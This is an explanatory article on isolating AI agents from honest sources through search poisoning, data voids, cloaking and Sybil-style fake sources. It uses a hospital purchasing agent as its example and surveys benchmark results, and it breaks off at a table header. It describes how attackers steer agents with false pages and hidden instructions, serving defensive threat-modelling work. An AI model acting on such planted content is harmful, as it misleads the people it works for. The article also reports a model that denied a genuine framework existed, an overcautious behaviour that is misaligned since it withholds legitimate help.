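# Eclipse-style isolation of AI agents: when an adversary controls what an agent can search, retrieve and reach

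## What it means to isolate an AI agent from honest sources

An eclipse attack isolates one participant in a computer network by surrounding it with machines the attacker controls. The victim keeps running and receiving messages, but all or nearly all of them pass through the attacker, who can drop or change them. The idea comes from research on peer-to-peer networks, in which computers exchange data directly and no central server holds a master copy.

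AI agents can end up in a similar position. An agent is a language model that works in a loop, calling tools such as search and acting on what they return. Anything it learns after training comes from sources outside the model, such as web pages, databases, tools, search services and other agents. Someone who controls enough of these sources may be able to steer the agent without touching the model or seeing its instructions. The harm can go beyond a wrong answer because agents also take actions. In January, CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, asked the public for ways to secure agent systems, citing the real-world effects of their autonomous actions.

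### One turn of the loop

Suppose a hospital uses an agent for purchasing. A buyer asks it to check whether a supplier of surgical gloves holds a valid safety certificate and, if so, to order 5,000 pairs. The model turns the request into a search query, and a search tool returns ten results. Software then selects documents and gives their text to the model, a step known as retrieval. The agent reads the supplier's own site, a trade directory and a page that appears to belong to the body that issued the certificate. It concludes from these that the certificate is valid and sends the order through the hospital's ordering system. It then records that the supplier is certified, with the date of the check, in its memory, where it keeps notes between tasks. The agent may place next month's order based on that note alone, without searching again.

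Every step after the search depends on what the search returned. If a fraudulent supplier wrote all three pages, the model can read and reason about them correctly and still order worthless gloves. Nothing in the three pages shows that a fourth page, such as a regulator's warning, exists. The buyer cannot tell that a page is missing either, because they see only an order confirmation and perhaps a sentence of explanation.

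### Eclipse attacks and Sybil attacks

*Defending against Eclipse attacks on overlay networks*, by Singh, Castro and colleagues, described the attack in 2004 for networks in which each computer, or node, keeps a list of neighbours and reaches everyone else through them. An attacker who controls a large fraction of the neighbours of honest nodes can "eclipse" those nodes by dropping or rerouting messages sent to them. The isolation can be partial, but in the extreme case the attacker controls all the traffic.

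People often confuse this kind of isolation with the Sybil attack, in which one party poses as many separate identities. *The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) introduced the name. Many networks protect themselves by storing a file on several machines or sending the same request to several machines. This works only if the machines belong to different parties. If one party runs them all under different names, five matching answers still come from a single source. If the glove supplier owned five seemingly independent review sites, that would be a Sybil attack on the purchasing agent.

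Keeping out fake identities does not fully protect a node from isolation. Singh and colleagues assumed a working defence against Sybil attacks, which limits the attacker to a fixed fraction *f* of all nodes. In a loosely organised network, a node can look for a new neighbour by a random walk. It asks a neighbour, which passes the request to one of its own neighbours, and so on for *l* steps. If the walk reaches one of the attacker's nodes, that node returns another of the attacker's nodes. The chance of this is at least 1 − (1 − *f*)^*l*, or about 67% for an attacker with a fifth of the nodes and a walk of five steps. Each malicious neighbour makes the next walk more likely to return another, so the attacker's share of the node's neighbours keeps growing. More strictly organised networks resist better, though in large simulated ones a colluding fifth of the nodes still captured about 80%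 of the top-level entries in the neighbour tables.

The attacker in this scenario exploits how honest nodes find one another, without forging any identities. An agent likewise relies on search results and links to find sources, and on descriptions to choose tools. A hospital could verify that every site its agent reads belongs to a different, real company, but the agent would still be isolated if the attacker chose which companies' pages the search tool returned.

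### Full, partial and topic-specific control

How isolated an agent is depends on the share of its sources that the attacker controls and the range of questions affected.

Under full isolation, everything the agent can reach passes through the attacker. The purchasing agent would be in this position if its only route to the web were a search-and-fetch service that the attacker ran. Checking other sources would not help, because the certifier's register, the recall notices and the news reports would all arrive through the same service, and the attacker could make them agree.

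Under partial control, the agent can still reach honest sources. For example, the attacker might own three of the ten search results while the certifier's genuine register is among the other seven. The outcome then depends on whether the agent opens the register and which page it trusts when they conflict. An agent that always stops after three results may read only the attacker's pages, which would isolate it fully even though the attacker controls only some of the results. Any estimate of the attacker's power should therefore account for the agent's habits.

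An attacker may also control only one topic, a case well known in peer-to-peer research. *Active Sybil Attack and Efficient Defense Strategy in IPFS DHT* (de Moura Netto, Cholez and Ignat, 2025) describes eclipse attacks as isolating either a target node or target content. In *Exploiting KAD*, Steiner, Biersack and En-Najjary had earlier made a single keyword unfindable in a file-sharing network while the entries for it were still on ordinary users' machines. For an agent, the equivalent is a subject, such as one supplier, on which the attacker wrote nearly everything the agent can find. The agent would still answer questions about every other supplier properly, so a general test of its accuracy would show nothing wrong.

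Such subjects are common on the web, and researchers call them data voids. *What You See Is Not What AI Gets* (2026) defines a data void as a query for which the amount of authoritative, high-quality indexed content falls below some threshold. The less of this content there is, the less competition an attacker's pages face and the more easily they dominate the results. A search for a small glove manufacturer fits the definition because few people have written about the company, and a fraudulent manufacturer can choose a name that nobody has used before.

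In *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026) tested what an attacker could achieve just by publishing web pages, without access to the model, tampering with the search engine or influencing training. They created 56 data voids, published one page for each, and put related questions to ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro. The models used material from the page or linked to it in 31% of responses, and in 42.3% when the page was on a better-established site or one that the researchers had submitted for indexing. Only 26.8% of the responses that cited or used the page included a warning about it.

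These figures count appearances, so a response that cited the page but cast doubt on it still counted as a success for the attacker. They also depend on the user already asking in the attacker's terms. This is a mild assumption for the purchasing agent, because a buyer who wants to check a supplier will type the supplier's name.

### False information needs no hidden instructions

Much of the security work on agents concerns indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent retrieves, and the model may obey them as if they came from its user. In the glove example, a page might contain a hidden line telling any AI reader to approve the supplier. Schlichtkrull (2025) argues in *Attacks by Content* that the attacker doesn't need the hidden line, because false, slanted or incomplete information can lead the agent to place the same order.

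An attacker can address a model directly or leave material for it to find, and in either case can use instructions or data. Researchers had already studied three of these four combinations. Schlichtkrull calls the fourth, data left for an agent to find, an attack by content.

For example, one seller might offer an airline ticket for £100 and tell the reader to ignore competitors even if they are cheaper, while another offers a ticket at the same price and promises to refund 90% of it after three days. A filter could in principle catch the first seller's command, but the second seller's text contains only an offer. An agent looking for the cheapest ticket should accept that offer if the refund is real, but if the promise is a lie, the agent loses its user's money while doing exactly what the user asked.

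Filters that look for hidden commands therefore have nothing to find. A certificate number and an expiry date look the same on a fraudulent supplier's page as on an honest one, and Schlichtkrull cites earlier work showing that wording alone generally does not separate true claims from false ones. Training the agent to resist all persuasion would not solve the problem, because an agent that never changes its conclusions in response to what it reads has no use for search. The agent needs outside evidence about the claim and about whoever makes it, so Schlichtkrull proposes automated fact-checking as the defence. Isolation is dangerous because it removes the outside evidence that such a check would use.

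To test how readily models accept such material, Schlichtkrull gave 19 of them 60 invented scenarios. In each, a search had returned one misleading document, and the model had to decide whether to include it in a summary for the user. The most cautious model included 61.7% of the documents, and the average was 88.6%. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and they made only one decision per scenario. The result is good evidence that models did not start out suspicious, but much weaker evidence about how an agent would behave if it could check other sources. Attacks of this kind already exist, at least in crude form. Schlichtkrull points to fake marketplace listings that warn human readers away and target automated buyers.

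Isolation also differs from training-data poisoning, in which an attacker spreads text in the hope that a developer will train a future model on it. If the attack works, the model learns the falsehood and retains it even with every tool switched off. Isolation corrupts the agent's inputs but leaves its model sound, so one honest source may be enough to correct the agent, unless it has already acted on the falsehood or saved it to memory.

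An agent can run short of honest sources on a topic without anyone having planned it, and from the outside this can look like deliberate isolation. In March 2025 the company NewsGuard reported that chatbots repeated false claims from a network of pro-Kremlin sites in 33% of answers, and suggested that the network was "grooming" the models by flooding the web. *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, an audit of four chatbots the following month, found much lower rates. Of 416 responses, 5% supported a false claim and 8% referred to the sites, almost always after questions about details too obscure for reputable outlets to have covered. Successful poisoning should have affected answers to all kinds of questions, so the audit attributes the references to these gaps in coverage, called data voids, which the chatbots met while searching. That is an inference from 13 prompts, made without access to the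 chatbots' training data, but it fits the pattern better than grooming does.

### An analogy, and the other names in use

"Eclipse" is an imperfect analogy for agents. Counting a node's neighbours makes sense because they are more or less interchangeable, but an agent's sources differ in authority. The certifier's register should outweigh a hundred trade directories, so a figure such as "30% of sources" means little unless one knows which 30%. A model also has knowledge from its training, which gives it some protection on well-known facts but none on whether a new supplier's certificate is still valid this week.

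An isolated AI agent lacks a protection that IPFS, the file-storage network de Moura Netto and colleagues studied, gives its users. An attacker can hide an IPFS file, but the recipient can detect a substitute because each file's identifier derives from its contents. An ordinary sentence on a web page, such as a claim that a supplier is certified, has no such built-in check, so an attacker can hide the true statement and supply a false one.

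Researchers who study agents mostly use other terms. In *How Adversarial Environments Mislead Agentic AI?*, Zhan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) use "adversarial environmental injection" for an attack in which an adversary builds a "fake world" around an agent by tampering with what its tools return. They call this adversary a man-in-the-tool, after the man-in-the-middle who intercepts network traffic. Their formal model assumes full isolation, in which the agent has no independent channel for verifying anything. But their search-poisoning experiments, run on a test harness named POTEMKIN, give the adversary only partial control, replacing one, three or five of ten retrieved passages. Readers who meet the phrase "fake world" in this literature may therefore need to check how much of the agent's environment the adversary controlled in the experiments.

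Google DeepMind researchers use a broader label, "AI agent traps". According to The Decoder's *Google DeepMind study exposes six traps that can easily hijack autonomous AI*, the label covers everything from falsified data spread over several sources to misleading summaries aimed at the human who supervises the agent. *ECLIPSE* (Zhao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents a prompt-injection framework in which the attacker is the agent's own user and also manipulates tool descriptions. Despite the similar name, this framework works through instructions and does not involve cutting an agent off from honest sources.

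Anyone who defends an agent or judges its defences needs to know how much control over its sources is enough to change what the agent concludes or does, and which defences still work at that level of control. These two questions have to be answered together. For example, requiring several sources to agree before the hospital's order goes out may well stop a supplier that owns three of ten search results, but it gives no protection against an attacker who runs the search service and can supply as many agreeing sources as needed.

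## List what the agent depends on and who could control it

A defender starts by listing every party that handles a piece of information between its publication and the moment the model reads it. The hospital, for example, may know which company it pays for web search but not where that company gets its results. Until someone finds out, nobody can tell whether an attacker could control three of ten search results or all ten. The agent's logs are a better starting point for the list than its design documents, because an agent that can follow links reaches sites nobody planned for.

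Each party may be able to alter, omit, reorder or delay information, or show one reader a different version from the one others see (a split view). The table gives the usual answers for six dependencies, assuming the agent uses encrypted connections and checks certificates, the digital credentials a site uses to prove its name.

| Dependency | Who usually runs it | Alter | Omit | Reorder | Delay | Split view |
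|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Page host | Site owner, publishing platform, delivery network | Yes | Its own pages only | Its own pages only | Yes | Yes |
| Search index and ranking | Search company | Titles and extracts | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Search API | Search company, reseller or scraper | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Tool server | Software vendor, business partner or in-house team | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
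| Network path and name lookup | Internet provider, cloud host, lookup service, office proxy | Only if it can decrypt traffic | Whole sites | Only if it can decrypt traffic | Yes | By blocking some readers |
| Cache | Delivery network, search service, the agent's own software | Yes | Yes | Stored result lists | Yes | Yes |

### From the page to the model

Several parties can be involved in hosting a page. The certifier writes its register of valid certificates, but a content delivery network (CDN), which keeps copies of sites close to readers and filters their traffic, may decide whether the agent can reach it. On a forum, the platform's owner can change or remove what a user wrote. None of these parties can hide a regulator's warning published on a site they don't host.

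The company that runs a search index, a stored record of the web, can use its ranking to control which pages an agent finds first, or at all. Under Google's spam policies, sites that manipulate their rank or the AI-written answers in its search may be ranked lower or removed from the results. Outsiders have occasionally controlled results too. Freedom of the Press Foundation discovered that someone had removed one of its articles from search by misusing a public Google tool for refreshing outdated results. Over about seven weeks, that person targeted the article nine times and two articles by another writer 21 times. Google confirmed the abuse and fixed the flaw. The articles stayed online throughout, so checking the page host would not have revealed the problem.

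Most agents reach an index through a search API, a service that takes a query from software and returns results as data. Its operator may own the index, buy results from a company that does, or scrape them from a public search engine. Many of these services also fetch the pages and pass on their text. When they do, the agent never contacts the original sites, and the operator can do everything in the table.

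Tool servers supply the rest, such as data from a supplier database or the hospital's stock records. Singapore's AI safety institute (Singapore AISI, 2026) notes that models usually reach tools through external integrations, whose outputs vary in structure and content and may follow patterns that were not in the model's training data. This may make it hard for a model to detect an odd reply. The inventory entry for each tool needs to name at least the server's operator and the owner of the data behind it.

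Internet providers, cloud hosts and the lookup service that turns a site's name into a network address sit between the agent and all of these. With encryption and certificate checks, these parties can block or slow a site but can't change its pages undetected. An office proxy that decrypts traffic to inspect it is an exception, so whoever controls it belongs high on the list.

Caches, which store copies of data to save time, can mislead an agent even without an attacker. Suppose the certifier withdraws the glove supplier's certificate on Monday, and the search service refreshes its copy of the register once a week. An agent that orders on Thursday may read an old page that still lists the certificate as valid. The inventory should record how old each cache's copies can get. The agent's memory can also be out of date.

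### Sites that treat an agent differently from its user

A split view is the hardest of the five to notice, because a person who opens the same address to check sees an ordinary page. Chen, Chen and Karray (2026), in *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web*, measured how common it is on popular sites. They fetched each page as a normal browser and as various AI agents, all within a minute or two, changing only the name declared to the site. Pages also change by themselves, through rotating headlines and advertisements, so the researchers fetched each one several times as a browser and counted only differences beyond that variation. Without this correction, comparing two browser visits would have flagged 7.2% of sites, nearly as many as comparing a browser visit with an AI agent visit.

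The final sample contained 4,705 sites from a list of the 10,000 most popular. A visitor identifying itself as ChatGPT-User received the same page as the browser on 74% of them, a different page on 5% and a refusal on 21%. Only 0.5% of sites refused a visitor identifying itself as Firefox, and 5.7% refused an unknown research bot. Most of the differing pages were unrelated to AI, since the unknown bot also received altered pages on 2.9% of sites. Only four sites gave AI visitors text addressed to AI systems that browsers did not receive. On three of them, the text was harmless notes or documentation. The fourth, a major news publisher, gave every AI visitor a page containing a bank's sponsored copy, which neither human readers nor Google's crawler received.

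On popular sites, an agent is far more likely to lose an honest source than to receive a doctored one. The losses also vary by sector. Chen and colleagues found that retail, travel, finance and government sites tended to refuse automated visitors of every kind. A purchasing agent could be refused a regulator's recall notice but still be able to open a fraudulent supplier's page, so the evidence it found would favour the supplier even without an attack. A "refused" entry in the log should therefore count as a missing source, not as a search that found no warning.

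Two CDNs, Cloudflare and Akamai, served 49% of the sites but accounted for 75% of the refusals. When agents fetched pages for a user, 88% of the refusals came from sites whose published crawling rules did not forbid the visit, so reading those rules would not have predicted them. Anthropic's own fetcher, which sites can recognise by its network address, received 77% of the pages that sites had refused to the researchers' imitation of it. Sites will probably treat an agent that a hospital builds on open software as they treated the imitation.

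These figures describe one week in October 2026. The researchers could not send their main tests from an AI company's network addresses, so they would have missed most page versions reserved for genuine agents. They also sampled established sites, whereas a fraudster would build a new one, so the rarity of such pages among popular sites is weak evidence about sites built to deceive. *A Whole New World* (Shaked Zychlinski, 2025) describes a site that recognises agents by their predictable traits and shows a hostile version only to them.

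### Does Google give automated visitors altered results?

Search engines can show split views too. Since September 2026, companies that query Google automatically to track their customers' rankings have reported result pages that look normal but list the wrong sites. Montti (2026), in *Google Is Poisoning Search Results For Rank Trackers*, suggested Google may be doing this to deter AI companies from scraping its results. If so, an agent whose search tool relies on scraping could also be reading such pages.

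Nozzle, one of the tracking companies, provides the fullest data in *Poisoned Google SERPs* (a SERP is a search engine results page). It identified the sites that normally appeared for each query between 20 August and 9 September, and called a page poisoned when fewer than half of them turned up anywhere in the results. By that measure, 22.6% of its searches after 13 September had a poisoned first or second page, against 0.28% before. The share peaked at 43.5% on 30 September. For example, a search for "white label local seo" lost all nine of its usual first-page sites within three days, and the replacements included a Jackson Hole steakhouse and USA.gov. *Google feeds rank trackers swapped results on 8% of pages, Nozzle finds* (Rijo, 2026) takes its 8% figure from an earlier edition, before Nozzle added the second page of results and almost two more weeks of data.

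Other companies describe the same pattern. DemandSphere found wrong results in 11% of its daily checks (Rijo, 2026, *Google returns wrong results on 11% of DemandSphere's daily rank checks*). *Semrush confirms 'poisoned' Google results are impacting SEO tools* (Goodwin, 2026) reported that a third large vendor was affected. AccuRanker's data suggest that Google decides by browser session whether to return altered results, so two simultaneous searches for the same words can return different pages. When AccuRanker changed how it collected results, the altered pages became much rarer, while sessions without the change kept receiving them. A change in Google's ranking for everyone would not produce that difference.

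There is good evidence that Google treats some automated sessions differently, but little evidence of why. Schwartz (2026), in *Third-Party Google Rank Tracking Not Fully Working Now*, thinks the targets are AI bots and SerpApi, a company in a legal fight with Google, but presents this as an assumption. Google has made no statement about altered results. PPC Land quotes its comment on an August change to the links in its results, which mentions only "technical measures against evolving forms of abuse". In December Montti (2026), in *Google's AI Distillation Reports Add New Context To SERP Poisoning*, connected the affair to Google's efforts against distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. This is a possible motive, but Google hasn't confirmed it. Google might also be sending suspicious sessions to a cruder ranking that needs less computing, which could explain a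 search that seems to have matched only the word "local".

A paired test could settle the factual part. Researchers with no ranking product to sell would ask volunteers to search from their own browsers while automated sessions ran the same queries at the same minute, from the same places and on the same kinds of device. The volunteers would also repeat their searches to show how much results vary anyway, as in Chen and colleagues' design. The vendors mostly compare each page with its own history, which is weaker evidence because nobody recorded what a person saw at that moment. The researchers would also need to repeat the test through the search APIs that agents use, since a service with its own index should be unaffected. Only a statement or internal documents from Google could confirm the motive, but a defender can act without knowing it.

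### What each level of control costs

Publishing a page is the easiest way to get content to an agent, and on Reddit it takes only a free account. According to AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026), a coordinated set of Reddit posts led DuckDuckGo's AI summary to include the claim that Donald Trump had died of rabies in June.

People already sell this kind of influence. On 15 March 2026 China Central Television used its annual consumer rights broadcast to expose operators who seeded fake reviews online for money. *One Polluted Page Is Enough* (Luo and Chen, 2026) reports that the operators could get an invented brand into the top recommendations of mainstream Chinese AI assistants within hours. Sellers call the service generative engine optimisation, a name also used for legitimate marketing. An attacker can therefore buy this influence without having the technical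 skill to produce it.

It also shows how publishing can bring search rank, since a post on an established forum benefits from a reputation that a new site lacks. Luo and Chen classified the pages that a live search returned for 225 product queries, most of them Chinese. Pages that any account holder can write made up 23.2% of all results but 52.4% of first results, and 74% of the queries had at least one such page in the top three. The true shares may be higher, because the researchers counted unidentified sites as commercial. Results for safety certificate searches may be quite different from those for skincare or restaurants, so the hospital would have to measure its own.

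Many published attacks are less convincing once the hostile text has to rank high enough to be retrieved. In *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, a paper for the 2026 USENIX Security conference, Chang, Bao and colleagues argue that most experiments on indirect prompt injection skip this step, which is the hardest. The experimenters give the hostile text directly to the model, or arrange the test so that retrieval cannot miss it, for example by having the user ask about the latest email when that email is the hostile one. Chang and colleagues instead ran ordinary queries against 11 standard document collections. Hostile text not tailored for retrieval was never retrieved, regardless of collection size or query length.

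The objection is sound and applies to some of the work cited here. Luo and Chen's main experiment, for instance, rewrites pages that a search has already returned. But Chang and colleagues went on to show that an attacker who tailors the text can get it retrieved almost every time, at little cost, and that existing defences did not reliably stop this. They tested closed sets of documents searched by similarity of meaning, so the result applies more to a company's document store or mailbox than to a web search engine, which can also weigh a site's reputation.

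The barrier to retrieval is probably even lower for plain false content. The hostile text in these tests consisted of instructions, which have little in common with a question about, say, travel expenses. A false page about a glove supplier is about what the buyer searched for. Guerra and colleagues did not have to assume retrieval in their data-void experiment, because the chatbots found the pages through their own searches.

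The WebSec Benchmark gives some idea of how often ordinary searches bring hostile pages to agents. AIR Research Lab, part of the security vendor AIR Security, published it on 23 November 2026. *Every Major Search API Fed AI Coding Agents Malicious Content, Benchmark Finds* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the lab sent 4,719 coding queries to eight search APIs and examined more than 282,000 results. All eight returned malicious content at least once. In 534 searches the results included content "already known to be malicious", and a broader count of malicious or risky content came to 1,026. If every query went to every service, the 534 are about 1.4% of all searches. Rates for individual services ranged from 0.8% to 2.2%.

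"Malicious" here covers six patterns, including hidden instructions to agents, pages that imitate the names of real software packages, and abandoned sites that still rank well after someone else has taken them over. AIR sells security and has not released its scanner or queries, so outsiders can't check what triggered a match. The queries are also less natural than they sound, because the lab wrote them itself, making up 50 plausible searches for each of 850 recorded sessions in which coding agents had fixed real software faults. Even so, none of the queries mentioned anything malicious, and at these rates an agent that runs hundreds of searches a day would regularly meet such a page. The benchmark measured exposure, not harm, and Faisal mentions no category for ordinary lies, so a forged safety certificate might well have passed as clean.

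Controlling a search service is much harder than getting a page to rank in its results if the attacker has to break in or recruit an employee. It is easy if a developer chooses the attacker's service, because adding an unfamiliar free search tool to an agent gives the tool's operator everything in the third row of the table. Governments can sometimes get similar control by law, and anyone who buys the company that runs a service gets it too.

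How hard it is to gain a position on the network depends on where the agent runs. If it runs on a laptop in a hotel, an attacker who controls the hotel's network can block a site. If it runs in a hospital's data centre, the attacker would need to control the provider, the lookup service or the proxy. When traffic is encrypted, an attacker in most of these positions can only block or delay it, unless they also obtain a false certificate or the agent's software ignores warnings. So a network attacker is often less able to deceive an agent than someone with a well-placed forum post, even though the network position is far harder to gain.

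### Three search tools and one index

Suppose the hospital buys three search services instead of relying on one. The companies that sell them have different names, prices and offices, and the agent may order gloves only if at least two of the services find evidence of a valid certificate. The agent now appears to have three independent routes to the web.

An engineer filling in the inventory asks each company where its results come from. The first runs its own index, the second licenses results from the first, and the third buys them from a data provider that also licenses them from the first. A page that ranks in that one index can therefore satisfy the rule through all three tools, while a page missing from the index won't appear in any of them.

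Suppose the fraudulent supplier has a 10% chance of getting its page into the top results of any one index. With three separate indexes and independent chances, its probability of succeeding in at least two is 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³, or about 2.8%. With one shared index, the probability is 10%, the same as with a single tool. Paying for three services that share an index would still protect the hospital against outages at two of them.

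The example is invented, but the market makes it plausible. Nozzle (2025) observed that, as Google made scraping harder, more ranking tools came to depend on fewer data providers and put their own interface on top. DemandSphere at one point saw ordinary web results in ChatGPT coming from Google in addition to, or instead of, Microsoft's Bing. Ahn, Cammany and Sridhar (2026), who work for the search company Exa, claim in *WebCode* that Exa powers search for most of the largest coding-agent companies. If they are right, even a second coding agent from a different company may be no check on the first, because both could be using Exa.

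Suppliers may not know or disclose their sources, which can change without notice. The engineer can look for signs that the three tools share a source by sending them the same obscure queries. Shared mistakes are the best evidence from this test, such as the same dead link in fourth place or the same out-of-date extract from the certifier's register. Similar lists prove little, because good search engines should agree about good pages. The hospital can also publish a harmless page and note when each tool first finds it. If all three find it within the same hour after only one crawler has visited, the inventory should list them as one index until a supplier shows otherwise.

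## How far false sources move an agent's conclusions

An attacker who can publish or edit a page usually controls only part of what an agent reads, and several research groups have tested what agents conclude when some of their sources are false. In most of the tests, a small share of false material changed a large share of the answers, sometimes when only one page in ten was false. Results differ on which models resist best, and two tests rank the same pair of models in opposite order, so a defender needs to know how each test worked before relying on its figures.

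### One false article among thousands

In *Synthetic Web*, Shah and Ozgur (2026) used GPT-5 to generate four miniature internets about organisations, studies and events that do not exist. Because they controlled every article, they knew which statements were true. The four internets held 15,476 articles on 77 websites, and 43% of the sites were unreliable by design. An agent could open any article and run searches, which returned ten results at a time. It had up to 100 rounds of tool use, far more than most questions needed.

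The researchers put 587 questions to six models, ten times each, under two conditions. The search tool worked normally in one condition and placed one false article at the top of the agent's first search results in the other. That article gave detailed but invented evidence, such as figures from a study that nobody had carried out. All the true articles stayed in the index, and the agent could reach them from the same list or by searching again.

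GPT-5's accuracy fell from 65.1% to 18.2%. Among the older models, o3 fell from 48.4% to 16.7%, o1 from 39.0% to 8.4%, and GPT-4o from 27.2% to 3.8%. Two smaller models failed nearly every question in both conditions.

The agents searched little more when the false article was present. GPT-5 averaged 6.45 tool calls per question without it and 6.61 with it. Many failures came after only one or two calls, but more searching might not have been enough. On one question, GPT-5 made 162 calls and still put a series of events in the wrong order.

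The questions were answerable, because several articles supported each true claim and usually only one supported the false claim. A small sample of people, using the same search tool on questions from one of the worlds, scored 98% without the false article and 93% with it. They knew that the world was invented, but not whether the false article was present. The sample is too small for a general comparison of people and models, but the scores show that the task was possible.

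Two features of the design make the result worse than an average deployment would produce. Shah and Ozgur removed every question that GPT-5 could answer from memory in at least two of four attempts, so the agents had no prior knowledge to check the false article against. They also used a plain prompt, with no checking procedure built around the model. Both conditions would hold for a simple purchasing agent that looks up a new glove supplier, but not for an agent that answers questions about well-known facts.

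### How the effect grows with the attacker's share

In one part of their POTEMKIN experiments, Zhan and colleagues had five models judge claims from a fact-checking collection after retrieving ten passages, and varied how many of those passages were false. They measured "drift", the share of verdicts that were wrong, excluding cases in which the model declined to give one. Drift therefore measures confident error, and declining often doesn't count in a model's favor.

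For their benchmark, FORGE, Luo and Chen collected ten real pages for each of 225 product searches and replaced the main brand name on some of the pages with an invented one, leaving the rank, address and remaining text unchanged. A model then received all ten pages and had to recommend five products. It could not search again, so FORGE measures how a model weighs the evidence it has, not whether it would look for more. An attack succeeded if the invented brand appeared anywhere in the answer. With the top three pages altered, the success rate averaged 42.7% across 12 models and ranged from 13.3% to 73.8%.

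A third test, SearchGEO, used agents that could search repeatedly. In *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models 44 questions about health, finance, law and consumer technology. They replaced the first search result, or the first three of ten, with material promoting a product of the attacker's choice. A separate model judged whether the agent's final answer recommended that product. They assumed that the attacker had already managed to get material into the results.

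The table shows how attack success grew with the number of false sources. The FORGE column averages results for six open-weight models (which anyone can download and run) on electronics and home appliances. The SearchGEO column gives results for Gemini 3 Flash, the most vulnerable of the 13 models tested, when the false sources appeared independent of one another.

| False sources among ten | Wrong verdicts (Zhan and colleagues) | Invented brand recommended (Luo and Chen) | Attacker's product recommended (Chen, Ren and colleagues) |
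|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.2% | 13% | 39% |
| 2 | not tested | 25% | 55% |
| 3 | 55.8% | 36% | 77% |
| 5 | 57.9% | 50% | not tested |
| 7 | not tested | 62% | not tested |
| 10 | not tested | 78% | not tested |

The columns count different things, so their trends can be compared but their levels can't. In POTEMKIN, the models gave wrong verdicts 7.9% of the time with no false passages. One false passage in ten caused most of the increase above that rate, and the last two added almost nothing. In FORGE, the rate kept climbing. One likely reason is that a single passage can contradict a single claim, whereas a list of five products has to draw on several pages, and each genuine page offers a real brand for the list.

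Full control of the list did not guarantee success either. When all ten pages in FORGE carried the invented brand, Qwen3.6-27B still left it out of 56% of its answers. Two other models included it almost every time.

Chen, Ren and colleagues also tested the number of sources separately from the amount of repetition. Adding copies of one false source left the attack success rate for Gemini 3 Flash roughly flat, while adding sources that looked different raised it steeply. An attacker therefore gains from posing as several parties, as in a Sybil attack, and removing duplicate pages does little to stop this.

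In the same study, instructions hidden in a page succeeded in 0.3% of cases on average across the 13 models, while three false sources that agreed with each other succeeded in 24.8%. This supports Schlichtkrull's argument that an attacker doesn't need commands.

A control in *SafeGEO* (2026), a study of shopping recommendations, suggests that these attacks work because the altered pages contain false content, not because they are better written. Flawed products reached the top three recommendations 6.2% of the time with the original sources and 4.6% after a truthful rewrite. After misleading rewrites, the rate averaged 63.4%.

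### Does the first result matter most?

Luo and Chen placed a single altered page at each of the ten positions in the list, again with the six open-weight models. When the page was first, the models recommended the invented brand in about 13% of answers on average, and the two weakest models did so in 27%. The average fell to about 2% when the page was second and stayed low in later positions, although the same two weak models still recommended the brand in 11% and 13% of answers when the page was third.

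In Luo and Chen's searches, pages that anyone can write appeared in first place about twice as often as at any other rank.

Chen, Ren and colleagues found no significant effect of position when they moved their false sources to the top, middle or bottom of the list. This is compatible with the FORGE finding because the two tests differed. The SearchGEO comparison used three sources that supported one another, and only Gemini 3 Flash, while FORGE moved one page that no other page supported. A lone claim may need to be ranked first to be noticed, whereas three pages that agree are hard to miss anywhere in a list of ten. This is a guess, since nobody has run both versions on the same model. Shah and Ozgur placed their false article only at the top, so they can't say how much of the collapse in accuracy was due to rank.

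Demoting doubtful pages should give some protection against an attacker who controls one page, but SearchGEO gives no reason to expect the same protection against an attacker who controls three.

### What the model already knows

The effect of the same attack varied widely by subject. With three altered pages, the 12 models in FORGE recommended an invented brand in 22.8% of answers about phones and computers and in 81.7% of answers about restaurants. The rate was about 60% for supplements and personal services.

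Luo and Chen suspected that knowledge from training explained the gap. They asked the six open-weight models for recommendations without any web pages and measured how much the brands they named overlapped. Where the models agreed, they presumably all knew the market well. Attack success was lower in categories with more agreement, with a correlation of −0.65 across the 15 categories (−1 would be a perfect inverse relation).

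The experiment covered only fifteen categories, and other factors vary along with the model's knowledge. The best single predictor of success was the number of different real brands on the retrieved pages. A fragmented market makes each brand less familiar to the model, but it also leaves no obvious competitor for the invented brand to displace. The experiment can't fully separate these two effects.

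A side test in SearchGEO provides better evidence. Chen, Ren and colleagues asked models to recommend a "skill", an add-on that gives an agent a new ability, while three false sources promoted one that didn't exist. GPT-5.4-mini accepted the invented skill in 17 of 18 cases, although attacks on it had succeeded only 0.8% of the time in the main test. The newer GPT-5.5 accepted it in 16 of 18. In an earlier round of ten cases, GPT-5.4-mini gave the user the exact command to install the skill every time.

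The researchers' records show that GPT-5.4-mini ran only 1.36 searches per case in the main test and seemed to answer largely from what it already knew. This may explain the difference, because it couldn't have known anything about a skill that didn't exist. The skill test also differed in other ways, and 18 cases is a small number, but the difference between under 1% and 94% is too large to dismiss.

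Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepted none of the invented skills, but it also gave no useful answer in any of the ten cases when they used ordinary search results, with no attack. The cases concerned skills for OpenClaw, a real agent framework, and in eight of them the model denied that OpenClaw or its skills were genuine. An agent that rejects everything unfamiliar is hard to deceive, but it would also reject an honest new glove supplier.

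The hospital should test the agent on companies that are absent from the model's training data, because tests on familiar products will make the agent look safer than it is.

### Text added to a page the agent already uses

FORGE, POTEMKIN and SearchGEO guaranteed that false material would reach the model. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, also measured how often it would do so. Deep-research agents split a question into many searches and write a report with citations. The exact searches vary from run to run, which might seem to make the agents hard to target.

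The researchers ran 176 questions, in 11 groups of related questions, through the open-source systems STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink. The searches varied but kept returning the same user-written pages, so an attacker who can comment on such a page doesn't need to predict what anyone will ask. For example, one YouTube video turned up for all 11 questions in a group about comparing products.

For each group and system, Zhang and colleagues picked the user-written page that came up most often. They then took the extract of that page returned by the search tool and added about 13 words promoting an invented product or service. They made the change inside their test software, so nothing false reached the public web.

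| System | Pages retrieved per question | Runs in which the altered page came up | Reports naming the invented product | Same, counting only runs in which the page came up |
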